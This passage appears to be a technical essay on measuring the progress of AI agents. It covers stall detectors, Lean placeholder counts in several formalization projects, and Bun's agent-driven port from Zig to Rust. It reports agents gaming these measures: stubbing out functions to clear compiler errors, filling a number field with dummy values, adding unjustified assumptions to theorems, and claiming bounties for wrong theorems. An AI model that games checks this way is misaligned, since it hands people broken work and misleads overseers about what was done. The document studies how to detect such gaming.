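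These detectors take little compute and catch the simplest stalls, such as an agent that repeatedly sends the same failed search. They miss an agent that adds a new timestamp to each call, unless the user specifies which inputs to compare. They also miss repetition in different words, such as DeepEval's example of "Search for Paris weather" followed by "Look up the forecast in Paris". Both detectors would probably miss the 900-line rewrite in session 2 of the invented run, since the agent was always writing something new.

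Both detectors can also raise false alarms because, by their published rules, neither considers whether the result of a repeated call has changed. An agent that runs the same test command after every edit builds up repeats even if fewer tests fail each time. So does Prakash's ordering agent if it checks every morning whether the manager has approved the price. OpenRouter lets users exempt such calls, but they have to anticipate which calls will need an exemption.

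#### Drafts that stop changing

Semantic early stopping compares the meaning of successive drafts. In Shrivastava's experiment, one model wrote an answer to a question, a second criticized it, and the first revised it, for up to six rounds. After each round, the harness converted the draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated its distance from the previous draft's embedding. The harness stopped the loop after two small distances in a row, a patience of 2. On 60 test questions, this rule used 38 percent fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality.

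The comparison with simpler rules is less favorable. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53 percent, also without a detectable loss. Stopping after the first draft saved 86 percent and got a slightly higher average score. On these questions, the saving came from doing fewer rounds, and there's no sign that measuring meaning helped to choose the right round to stop at. Shrivastava points out that the answers were short and often needed no revision, so longer writing tasks would be a fairer test.

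Shrivastava's proof that the loop always ends relies only on the cap. The round number goes up by one each time, and the harness stops at the limit whatever the other signals are, so the proof would hold even if the writer produced random text. An earlier version of the project claimed that the drafts must settle on a fixed answer, but Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody had shown that language models behave this way. In the experiment, the distance between drafts shrank on average, but it shrank at every round in only about 5 percent of runs.

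The method can detect that an answer has stopped changing, but not whether it is right. It would also miss an agent that alternates between two quite different drafts, since the distance stays large and only the cap ends the loop. It could be badly misleading on code. The six-line correction in session 5 would hardly change the embedding of a large program, while the rewrite in session 2 might change it a lot.

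In one of Shrivastava's examples, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The draft grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds before the rule stopped it, with a quality score of 0.62. One of the two later drafts, which the rule would have skipped, scored 0.66. The difference is small and the scores come from a model, so it may be noise.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each test question would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, but none of the practical rules came close to it. A version that called the scoring model after every round used more than twice the tokens of the full six rounds and did no better. Picking the best version of a program with a fixed test suite is easy, because the harness can save each version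 with its count of failing tests and return to the one with the fewest.

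## Unfinished proofs in Lean formalization

An agent writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical arguments, can leave a marker wherever a proof is still missing. A program can count these markers, and the count looks like a better measure of progress than the number of failing tests. When no markers remain, Lean has checked a proof of every theorem stated in the file.

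Agents have reduced the number of unfinished proofs to zero in formalizations of research-level theorems. But the number can also fall when nothing has been proved, and it often rises when the work is going well.

### What "sorry" marks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. An author who doesn't have a proof yet can write the word `sorry` in its place:

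```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

When `sorry` stands in for the proof that `a + b = b + a`, Lean compiles the theorem with a warning, and other proofs can already use it. Replacing `sorry` with `exact Nat.add_comm a b`, which points to a proof in Lean's library, removes the warning. That proof covers every pair of natural numbers, while a thousand passing tests would cover only a thousand pairs.

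Formalization means translating existing mathematics into a language like Lean. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of about 1.9 million lines.

Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether the statement means what the mathematician intended, which people in the field call faithfulness. Most problems with the placeholder count come from this missing check.

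A theorem may contain no `sorry` itself but depend on a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) that does. Lean can trace what a theorem depends on, so a careful count includes any `sorry` in those dependencies.

### Why the count rises during good work

Suppose an agent has a theorem with one `sorry`. It states three lemmas, each with its own `sorry`, and proves the theorem from them, so the number of `sorry`s rises from 1 to 3. After the agent proves two of the lemmas, the count is back to 1, although most of the work may be done. A harness that records progress only when the count reaches a new low would record none until the agent proves the last lemma.

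A real project showed the same pattern. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, plotted the number of unfinished proofs while Claude Code formalized Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in geometry, from a textbook proof. The number reached zero after nine days, but it rose and fell along the way because the agent kept stating intermediate claims, proving some of them and dividing the proof up differently.

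At one point the count of unfinished proofs rose from 3 to 24. Lean limits how much computation it spends on each piece of a proof, and the agent had been raising this limit, sometimes to 64 times the lowest setting it used. One of the authors told it to make the whole project compile under the default limit. Removing the higher limits exposed 21 more unfinished proofs, which the agent completed partly by splitting large proofs into lemmas. The earlier count of 3 was too low because the project hadn't been compiling cleanly.

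### LeanMarathon's plan of lemmas

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a harness that plans for this splitting. It formalizes whole research papers, and they tried it on two papers about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The harness receives the paper and a separate file with the theorems to prove. Its plan, called the blueprint, is a Lean file that gives each lemma a formal statement, the same statement in mathematical prose, and a proof sketch that cites the lemmas it needs. At first, every proof is a placeholder.

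One agent, the Blueprinter, writes this plan. A Target-Reviewer, which can't edit anything, compares the target theorems with the file the researchers supplied, and proving starts only when it finds no mismatch. Workers then prove lemmas in parallel, each taking one whose dependencies already have proofs, so the plan fills in from the bottom up.

A Worker can add helper lemmas just before its own lemma, but it can't change the formal statement it has to prove. If it finds a fault in the statement, it files an issue. A Refiner, which also has the original paper, then repairs the affected part of the plan.

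No change enters the shared file until a program has run seven checks:

1. The file compiles, with no warnings except those for missing proofs.
2. Every lemma has a title, a prose statement and a proof sketch, and no proof is left half-written.
3. The formal and prose versions agree on whether the result is a lemma or a theorem.
4. Their names match.
5. No two results share a name.
6. The lemmas cited in the prose are the ones the Lean proof depends on.
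7. Some later lemma or theorem uses every lemma.

The last check is the most useful for measuring progress. Without it, an agent could prove many lemmas unrelated to the target, and each would look like progress.

The harness finished all three of its main runs, using GPT-5.5 for every agent:

| | Erdős–Graham paper | Problem 1196 | Problems 164 and 1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target theorems | 4 | 1 | 2 |
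| Lemmas and theorems newly proved | 111 | 44 | 103 |
| Lines of Lean in the final file | 8,513 | 3,988 | 14,592 |
| Placeholders left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds | 19 | 17 | 40 |
| Workers started | 58 | 33 | 111 |
| Cost at API prices | $257 | $189 | $624 |

The third run started from the finished file of the second, so its line count includes that file.

An earlier version of the harness failed on the Erdős–Graham paper. After about twelve days and eight restarts, it had produced 12,910 lines, about 50% more than the successful run, with 26 placeholders and none of the four targets proved. Zhang and colleagues blame two design choices. The old Refiner never saw the paper, so when a lemma was blocked, it invented machinery that wasn't in the paper. The old Workers were also allowed to give up on a lemma if they estimated that its proof would exceed a fixed number of lines, and they used this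 rule as an excuse. The new rules require Workers to identify a concrete defect, such as a counterexample, before giving up.

A project that has barely begun can also have a low `sorry` count. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent. After more than 24 hours on Problem 1196, it delivered a 24-line file containing one theorem and one `sorry`. That was 25 fewer placeholders than in the stalled 12,910-line file, but Aristotle had proved nothing. On the Erdős–Graham paper, Aristotle left only two gaps, but they were the two hardest parts of the argument.

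Long stretches of rework don't necessarily mean that a run will fail. In the run on Problems 164 and 1217, the Refiner reopened one lemma in ten separate rounds before it needed no further rework. Twelve times, a repair broke a finished proof and the harness replaced the whole proof with a placeholder. Each replacement raised the count of unfinished proofs but was correct, because the old proof no longer fitted the new statement.

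### Finding false statements by trying to prove them

Some placeholders remain because the statement is false. In the Erdős–Graham run, one lemma bounded a sum from above by an expression containing a logarithm, but its assumptions allowed the logarithm to be zero while the sum was positive. A Worker substituted suitable values and got 1 ≤ 0. Another lemma reduced to 4/3 ≤ 2/3. No agent could have proved either lemma, so the Refiner had to correct the assumptions.

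A formal statement can also be true for the wrong reason. If an infinite series doesn't converge, Mathlib assigns its sum the value 0. The first formal version of Problem 1196 put an upper bound on the sum of a series, so the bound held automatically if the series diverged. Readers of the paper would assume that the series converges, but the Lean version needed that as an explicit assumption. In Problem 164, a statement about a random process held for a process that never moves, so proving it established almost nothing about the process in the paper.

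The proof attempts also uncovered a gap in the published Erdős–Graham proof. The paper used an inequality over a range of terms, but its argument didn't guarantee the inequality at one end of the range. A Worker flagged the step, and the Refiner changed an intermediate lemma so that the conclusion still followed.

The most worrying case is a fourth attempt, on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The argument depends on much number theory that Mathlib lacks, and the harness didn't let agents assume results as axioms, so they represented a number field, a central object in the argument, by a record filled with placeholder values. The record compiled and passed all seven checks even though it proved nothing real.

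The run stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have. The dependencies between lemmas exposed the dummy here, but that seems partly luck. If the later steps had needed fewer properties of the number field, they might have succeeded.

### A missing condition in LCS-Bench

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe using agents to formalize a logic textbook without Mathlib, as the basis for a benchmark called LCS-Bench. They reject the number of placeholders as a measure of quality. They count a faithful statement as progress even if it still lacks a proof, and they require any statement that departs from the book to be undone, even if it has been proved.

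In one case, the textbook has a rule that something holds for all x if it can be proved for an arbitrary y. For y to be arbitrary, no assumption may mention it. Without this condition, someone could start from "if y is even, then y is even" and conclude "if y is even, then every number is even".

The agent left out the condition, which appears at the end of a long definition. Lean still accepted the rule, since a definition can be consistent Lean code and still be the wrong definition. The rule contained no `sorry`, so the mistake didn't increase the `sorry` count. It caused problems later, when an agent kept failing to prove a theorem that used the rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

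According to Feng and colleagues, an agent that inherits a faulty definition tends to patch around it, which is less work than rewriting it, and later agents build on the patch. Each workaround may help to close a placeholder, so the number of open placeholders can fall while the errors spread. Repairing the definition then means undoing all the work that depends on it. In this case, a human expert traced the dependencies back to the rule and restored the condition.

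The project's experts worked for about six person-months, gave feedback across more than 600 tracked issues, and directly rewrote roughly 30 percent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. A falling placeholder count would have reflected little of that work.

The paper gives two conflicting figures for the final share of proved theorems. Its introduction says 86 percent of theorems and lemmas were proved, but a later section reports complete machine-checked proofs for 81 of 145, or 56 percent. That section gives 86 percent as the share of textbook items that the team formalized at all, so the introduction may have misapplied that figure.

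Alternatively, the 86 percent may include theorems whose own proofs are finished but which depend on theorems with unfinished proofs. The benchmark excludes such theorems from its proving tasks. Either way, 56 percent is the safer figure for theorems that are fully proved, along with everything they depend on.

### Reaching zero without a proof

An agent has several ways to remove a `sorry` without supplying the proof it stood for. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes:

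| What the agent does | What the file then contains | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an axiom | The theorem, assumed without proof | A list of the axioms it depends on |
| Adds an assumption | "If every number has a larger prime, there are infinitely many primes" | Comparison with a frozen copy of the statement |
| Weakens the conclusion | "There is at least one prime" | Comparison with a frozen copy of the statement |
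| Changes a definition | The original sentence, but with "prime" meaning any odd number | Comparison with a frozen copy of the definition |
| Mistranslates the theorem at the start | "For every prime there is a larger number" | Comparison with the textbook |

Software can detect the first four. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has formalized large parts of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over hundreds of papers and books. The harness computes a fingerprint of every existing statement and definition before an agent starts proving, and again when the agent tries to finish. It rejects the work if any fingerprint has changed.

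The fingerprints come from the kernel's version of each statement rather than the file's text, because Lean code can alter other Lean code in ways a text comparison would miss. The harness also checks that the project compiles and that a finished proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's own.

Such checks matter more in longer runs because an agent may well lose track of what it was supposed to leave alone, and the fingerprints don't depend on its memory. The longest run in this project lasted more than nine days, and the harness had to compress the model's working record 606 times to keep it within the model's limit.

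Extra assumptions are harder to check for because some are legitimate repairs, like the convergence assumption in Problem 1196. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hypothesis laundering" for when an agent can't prove something and adds it to the theorem as an assumption, and "definition drift" for when the agent hides the missing step inside a definition. In both cases, the file can still compile without a `sorry`.

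Their remedy is an audit with seven checks. Software looks for leftover placeholders and extra axioms. A model called the Auditor then compares the main theorem's assumptions, conclusion, technical constraints and underlying definitions with the textbook. The last check is whether all the assumptions can hold at once, since contradictory assumptions would let an agent prove anything.

The Auditor has to give each assumption a source: a quotation from the book, something the book implies, or a specific technical requirement of Lean. "Implicit in the book" does not justify a technical requirement. An assumption with no source is removed unless there is evidence that the theorem needs it and a person agrees.

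One theorem in the book allows any "bowl-shaped" loss function, a type of penalty for estimation errors. An agent had added a growth condition on the penalty, called coercivity. The Auditor found no basis for this condition, and the team removed it along with three other additions.

Two other assumptions stayed in the Lean version, although they don't appear in the book's printed theorem. The first line of the book's proof introduces both and explicitly limits the proof to that case. Someone who compared the Lean version only with the printed theorem would have wrongly called these assumptions cheating.

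Another defense is to try to prove a statement's negation. When proof attempts stall in LCS-Bench, the agents look for a counterexample, and if they find one, the statement goes back for review instead of to another prover. This works well against false statements, but it can't catch a true statement that isn't the intended one, such as "for every prime there is a larger number".

### Lines and proved theorems in Agent Hunt

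Counting placeholders has many flaws. An alternative is to count only finished theorems and pay agents for them. Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) tried this in *Agent Hunt* with a different proof checker, Megalodon, where "Admitted" plays the role of `sorry`. One agent first wrote out 393 theorems from a topology textbook, without proofs, and estimated how hard each would be to prove. Four agents then competed to prove them for bounties in simulated money.

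The file grew from about 19,000 lines to 121,000 in less than three days. Like the size of Cursor's browser, that figure mainly measures the agents' activity. The paper lists 21 results with proofs of more than 400 lines and no gaps, either in the proofs or in the results they depend on. Those proofs total just under 20,000 lines, or about a fifth of the growth. The list leaves out shorter proofs, so the full share of finished work is higher.

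Some of the other lines went into long proofs that still depended on something unproved, including more than 15,000 lines for four lemmas. The agents also finished a 1,564-line proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A count of the placeholders inside that proof would be zero, even though it depends on an unproved fact about the circle.

Brown and colleagues closed this loophole with a checker that lets an agent mark a proof as complete only if everything the proof depends on is also complete. Otherwise, the agent has to leave it as "Admitted". This makes the number of finished theorems a much more reliable measure than the number of lines, but a coarse one, because it doesn't change while an agent builds the lemmas for a hard theorem. The agents could put bounties on such lemmas, which gave a finer signal. By the end, they had collected about 55 percent of the bounties, and 44 percent were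 still open.

The bounties also depended on agents running the right checker. One agent, Charlie, used the wrong version of Megalodon, committed wrong theorems and collected money for them. The researchers had to reset its balance by hand.

The researchers checked all the statements and definitions repeatedly, then froze them at the start so that agents couldn't make the theorems easier. Some errors still got through. The definition of sine and cosine listed several properties the functions should have, but a cosine that is always 1 and a sine that is always 0 satisfy all of them. Little of interest about circles follows from such a definition, which the researchers suspect is part of the reason the fact about the circle stayed unproved.

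Freezing a statement protects it even if it is wrong. The agents in this experiment could only write new definitions and work around the old ones. FormaTheoria handles this better by letting one kind of agent revise approved statements when they conflict with the sources, while all other work on the project pauses. LeanMarathon's Refiner has a similar role.

### Who checks the statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the textbook, so FormaTheoria uses a separate model to compare the two. This model doesn't see how the translating agent reached its result. It works from a checklist of common mistakes, such as moving part of the conclusion into the assumptions or confusing "for all" with "there exists". In one part of the project, 11 of 14 sections failed their first review.

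Nie and colleagues also ran a small trial on ten items. The agents translated six correctly without review and nine with it, and an improved checklist raised that to ten. The trial is too small for the difference between nine and ten to mean much, but four errors without review is a lot because later proofs build on these statements.

A reviewing model can still make the same mistake as the translating model. Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) therefore keep human judgment separate from automated checks in *Lea*. Their software labels a result "formalized" when it compiles without `sorry`, and "verified" when another program has replayed the proof in the kernel, matched the statements and checked the axioms. Only a mathematician can mark it "audited", and the software removes that label if anything the result depends on changes. In their case study, one agent proved a trivial restatement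 of an earlier lemma instead of its target and had to be corrected.

When the goal is a single theorem, a person only has to check its statement and the definitions it uses. Ilin and Nugent made this easy by writing their theorem by hand, in five lines, using only definitions already in Mathlib. The agent therefore couldn't make the theorem trivial through a definition of its own. Even if it stated its intermediate lemmas badly, the theorem would still be true as long as the kernel accepted the whole proof. Under those conditions, having zero placeholders is about as good a sign of completion as any agent's task offers.

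People who use a formalized textbook or library will use its intermediate results as well as its final theorems. When an expert (one of the two authors) reviewed the finished Grothendieck project as library code, only one of the agent's 62 new definitions was done properly. Many were too specific to be useful elsewhere. Ilin and Nugent then had agents spend two weeks on revisions. The agents improved the file names, the organization and the specific theorems the expert had listed, but the definitions didn't noticeably improve. The placeholder count was already zero before the review and stayed there, so it reflected neither the problems nor the revisions.

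## Compiler errors in Bun's port from Zig to Rust

An ordinary compiler checks much less than Lean's kernel does. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it doesn't check whether the program does what its users want. In May 2026, agents porting Bun from Zig to Rust cleared about 16,000 compiler errors in roughly half a day, but the program still crashed on startup.

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and includes a package manager and a test runner. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he had agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner. The agents ran largely on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Claude Code runs on Bun. The account is fairly open about mistakes, but it comes from the company that sells the model.

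Bun moved to Rust because of memory errors. A Zig programmer has to arrange for each piece of memory to be released, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because some code released memory twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The agents took 11 days and used about $165,000 of tokens at API prices.

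### From files to errors to tests

Before the port, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent did a task, two others looked for faults in its work, and a fourth applied the corrections.

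The measure changed as the work moved on:

| Phase | What the agents had to bring to zero | Starting value | What could still be wrong at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig files without a Rust version | 1,448 | The code might not compile |
| Compilation | Compiler errors | About 16,000 | The program might not start |
| First runs | Bun commands that crash | Not published | The commands might give wrong results |
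| Testing | Test files that fail | 972 in the first CI run | Behavior that no test covers |

The first of these measures is the weakest. In a guide to migrations like this one, Anthropic (2026) recommends a script that counts a file as done when its translation exists on disk. An empty file would pass, so only the reviewing agents could catch a worthless translation. Sumner had banned the compiler from this phase because it takes minutes to run. On May 4 alone, the agents committed nearly 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. The final change had about a million lines.

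The phases follow the same order as the three counts in the invented port, because no test can run until the program compiles. Once a measure reached zero, it had to stay there for the rest of the work. An agent repairing a failing test could still break the build, but the next build would then fail.

Anthropic's guide also advises that when reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the person in charge should add a rule to the translation guide and have the agents retranslate the affected files, rather than repair them one by one. This temporarily raises the number of unfinished files, much as LeanMarathon's repairs put placeholders back into finished proofs.

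### What the 16,000 errors measured

In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists a step of fixing about 1,600 compiler errors, but then quotes Sumner's figure of about 16,000 for the same step. Sumner's chart also starts at about 16,000, at 12:40 a.m. on May 6, so 1,600 is almost certainly a mistake. The agents fixed the errors in 1,610 commits, at about ten errors per commit, and the 1,600 may come from that commit count.

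The compiler would not have reported all 16,000 errors at first. Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, but parts of the old Zig program did. The agents first had to move code around to break these circles, and removing that obstacle raised the count by revealing the 16,000 errors.

Fixing one error can also reveal others on a smaller scale. Rust's build tool, Cargo, doesn't check a crate until the crates it depends on have passed. If one crate has a single error and ten crates that depend on it have 50 errors each, the compiler first reports 1 error, and fixing it raises the count to 500. Conversely, if 200 places use a type whose definition has a misspelled name, correcting that word removes 200 errors.

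A harness that tracks only the total error count could therefore classify a major advance as a major setback. It would do better to also record how many crates compile, and to reset its best value whenever the code's structure changes. Sumner's workflow went through the errors crate by crate, which gave the agents a more stable target than the total.

To keep the agents from interfering with each other, the workflow ran the compiler at the start of each pass and saved the errors to a file. The list went out of date as the agents worked, and any new errors caused by a repair would not appear until the compiler ran again. The falling counter in Sumner's animated chart changes when commits arrive, so it appears to be a reconstruction of the work rather than a series of compiler readings.

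Bun still didn't work when the compiler error count reached zero. The agents used `cargo check`, which analyzes code without producing anything that can run. Once the check passed, the pieces failed to link into one program. After the agents fixed that, Bun crashed on startup. The next targets were small, such as getting Bun to print its version number and then to run a single test file.

### Clearing errors without fixing them

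Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and some agents met the request by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right names and inputs but don't do the work. For example, replacing a decompression function with a stub that returns an empty result removes the function's compiler errors, but the program can no longer decompress files with it. Agents also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds.

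Sumner responded by telling the reviewing agents to reject code with these comments. He told them that if a workaround needs a paragraph of justification, the code is wrong and needs fixing. He reports that the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

An agent could get around the rule by leaving a stub without a comment. Changing the measure gives better protection, because a stub that crashes shows up when someone runs the command, and a stub that returns the wrong answer fails any test that depends on that answer. An agent that cheats on one count therefore usually creates more work for itself or another agent on the next.

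At least one placeholder got through every phase. Bun keeps a list of long filenames and adds blocks of storage as the list grows. In the Zig version, these blocks held up to 2,048 entries. An agent wrote 64 instead, with a comment saying that a later phase should replace the number, but that never happened. This cut the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The Rust compiler didn't flag the placeholder because 64 is a valid value, whereas Lean gives a warning when a proof is missing.

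Anthropic's guide has agents leave a standard "TODO" comment wherever they can't translate something confidently. Counting those comments before a merge would work much like counting `sorry`s, provided the agents always leave one.

### Reviewers that saw only the change

One bug that reviewers caught was the kind of memory error the port was supposed to prevent. When Bun starts another program, the two communicate through a pipe. An agent had written code that passed this pipe to a library, libuv, to be closed. The library closes the pipe slightly later and then frees its memory. But Rust automatically frees memory once the code that owns it has finished, so libuv would use memory that was already free and then free it again.

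This code compiled without errors because the compiler can't track what libuv does after the handover. A second Claude with its own context reviewed the change. It didn't see the first agent's reasoning and was told to assume the code was wrong. It described the fault, and the fix was to stop Rust from releasing the pipe. Sumner shows three such bugs in code that compiled and says there were many more.

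Unlike a transcript judge, a reviewer that never sees the author's explanation can't be persuaded by it. In the trial on three files, the reviewers also compared each Rust file with its Zig original. But their verdicts are still a model's opinion, and Sumner gives no figures for how often they missed a fault or reported a false one. Sumner says two reviewers checked every translated line, so they probably saw most of the code that caused trouble later.

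### The old test suite as a standard

Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that use Bun from the outside, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. If the tests had called Zig functions directly, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have weakened them.

The old program's behavior also gives a translation a clear standard of correctness, which a new program lacks. Sumner didn't have to decide what Bun should do in thousands of odd cases because people had settled that over several years, before any agent had a reason to make the tests easy.

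On Linux, the test suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, with almost 1.4 million checks. In the first CI run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026) quotes a post from about May 9 in which Sumner said that 99.8 percent of the existing suite passed on one version of Linux. If he was counting tests, about 120 still failed. On May 14, a build passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port.

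The pass rate fell after first reaching 100 percent. Sumner's chart shows at least three builds before the final one that passed on all six platforms, but the four test builds just before the final one each had failures on every platform. Agents were also cleaning up the code during this period, and some tests may be unreliable, so the failures don't necessarily mean the translation got worse. But a full pass applies only to the version that passed, so a harness has to rerun the whole suite after later changes.

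Bun's test runner was itself part of the port, so a badly translated runner could in principle report passes for tests it had never run. Sumner says he checked by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. The published number of individual checks also helps detect skipped tests, since a runner that skipped them should report fewer checks than the old runner did.

#### Did the agents change the tests?

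A Hacker News user, xiphias2, looked at the commits and accused the agents of changing the tests to make them pass. Sumner replied that the port deleted no test files, skipped no existing tests and removed no assertions from them. It changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and most of the added lines were new tests. Five of the new tests were marked as skipped or unfinished to track known bugs that no test had covered before.

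One of the changed tests had started to fail because Bun had improved. The test checked that Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 nested levels, which used to exhaust the memory set aside for the task. The Rust version used less of this memory and read the file successfully, so the team raised the depth to 200,000 to cause the error again.

Another user objected to a one-millisecond pause in a test. Others answered that the pause fitted the test's description and that, according to the commit message, the change restored an earlier version. xiphias2 welcomed Sumner's reply but said the test changes would have been easier to review separately. That seems right, and with so few files affected, someone could also run the original versions of the changed tests on the new program and explain each failure.

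#### How much a full pass is worth

Tests can miss serious faults in a translation. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) examined eleven systems that use language models to translate C programs into Rust. He ran the released translations and the original programs on newly generated inputs. He found 160 separate faults, with at least one in every system's translations. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault.

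In one case, the C function calculates n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation calculates n². Both give 0 for n = 0 and 1 for n = 1, but for n = 3 the C gives 15 and the Rust gives 9. The system recorded the function as passing two checks. One of these checks could only use 0 or 1 as input, and a flaw in its setup kept it from ever reaching the comparison.

Another case supports Sumner's decision to use the tests that Bun already had. One system ran 14 tests of its own on a translated library, but none of them called a function that adds part of a text to a buffer. The translated function ignored the requested length and added the whole text. The library's own test for that function fails on the Rust version.

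Most of these systems had much less thorough checks than Bun's test suite, so Hassnain's failure rates don't apply to Bun. But he also found that only one of the 34 systems he surveyed had reported trying its check on translations known to be wrong. Anthropic's guide recommends such a trial, because a test suite is useful only if it fails on broken code. Sumner doesn't mention one in his account of Bun. Planting a few hundred small faults in the program and counting how many made the tests fail would have given a better idea of what a 100 percent pass rate meant.

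Developers without a usable test suite can compare the original program with the port. The guide describes how Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved a program from Python to TypeScript, producing 165,000 lines in a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and listed every difference in their output. Seven scenarios can't cover much of a program that size. Further tests, run overnight for four nights, found faults the scenarios had missed.

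### Nineteen regressions and a delayed release

By July 8, the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He explains several of them:

- Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true). The Rust version used a kind of assertion that release builds leave out. One of these also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes failed in release builds but worked in debug builds.
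- When text in a two-byte encoding ended with a stray byte, the Zig code ignored it. The Rust function crashed.
- Rust stops a program that goes past the end of a list, while Bun's Zig builds for Mac and Linux didn't check. The agents had copied an off-by-one mistake from the Zig code, and the placeholder of 64 made it possible to reach. Bun then crashed.
- Bun processed color codes in a message after filling in the text instead of before. A package called "oxfmt" appeared on the screen as "oxfmtr".

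All of these compiled and passed the test suite. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss the first one because the lines match.

Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only what people had found by then. The Rust version had reached many users through Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Sumner took the lack of complaints as a good sign, which it is, but Claude Code is a single program and probably uses only some of Bun's features.

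*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of missed dates, starting with July 7. The delay isn't a clean measure of the port's faults because the release also contained a lot of unrelated work. Later bug counts, such as the 166 issues that *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports as fixed in October, have the same problem.

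Bun 1.4 also shows how much a program's own tests can leave out. The team measures compatibility with Node.js, the older program Bun is meant to replace, by running Node's tests. Bun 1.4 passed 191 of 224 tests for encrypted connections and 22 of 110 for the debugging interface. These failures aren't evidence against the translation, because a faithful port keeps the old program's shortcomings, and the Zig version, Bun 1.3, passed fewer tests in both groups.

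### Objections to the merge

Andrew Kelley raises the best objection to relying on the tests in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Bun's Zig code had many bugs that the test suite hadn't caught, so he asks why anyone should trust the same suite to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code. Kelley created Zig and has a long-standing quarrel with Sumner, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

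Part of the answer is that this time the test suite only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler dealt with many of the memory errors the tests used to miss. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) also defends the port as a disciplined process that combined the tests with translation rules, trial runs and reviewers. Calling the code "unreviewed" is too strong if review by models counts, and Sumner read a lot of it himself.

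But Kelley is right about behavior that no test covers. The compiler can't compare that behavior with the old program's, and the reviewers missed some differences, as the 19 regressions show. In the discussion that xiphias2 started, a programmer working on a Rust version of TypeScript said that the project passed all its tests and still had many bugs.

Kelley also disputes how much credit Rust deserves for Bun's gains in speed and size. He says that Zig had long supported the optimization behind the speedup, and that the work to reduce Bun's size was unrelated to the change of language. Sumner says the port itself did account for some of the reduction, though partly because the Zig code had overused one of Zig's features. Even if Rust did cause the speedup, that wouldn't be evidence that the translation is faithful.

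Liu (2026) is more concerned about maintenance. No person has read all 6,755 commits, so an engineer tracing a strange fault in six months will be working on a system nobody has ever fully understood. Sumner answers that the Rust code follows the Zig code so closely that anyone who knew the old version can read the new one. That should help his team as long as the code stays recognizable, but they plan to rewrite it gradually in a more natural Rust style. A commenter in the Zig forum's thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that the $165,000 therefore paid for an unfinished rewrite. The pass rate isn't evidence either way, because Bun's tests don't measure how readable the code is.

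### Counting "unsafe" blocks

Critics have also measured the port by its number of `unsafe` blocks, which are sections of code that programmers label to allow operations that the compiler can't verify. Since Sumner chose Rust for its memory checks, this number gives some idea of how much of the code escapes them. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the team generated with AI, found 13,365 of these blocks. By July, they contained about 4 percent of the code.

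*slopcoding at 90k github stars* reports that Bun has about twice the density of unsafe blocks of Deno, another program that runs JavaScript and is written in Rust. A commenter in *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, who had worked on Deno, thought the comparison missed that the code connecting Deno to its JavaScript engine, much of it unsafe, is in a separate repository, while Bun keeps nearly everything in one. The engines are written in C++, so any Rust program that uses them needs some unsafe blocks.

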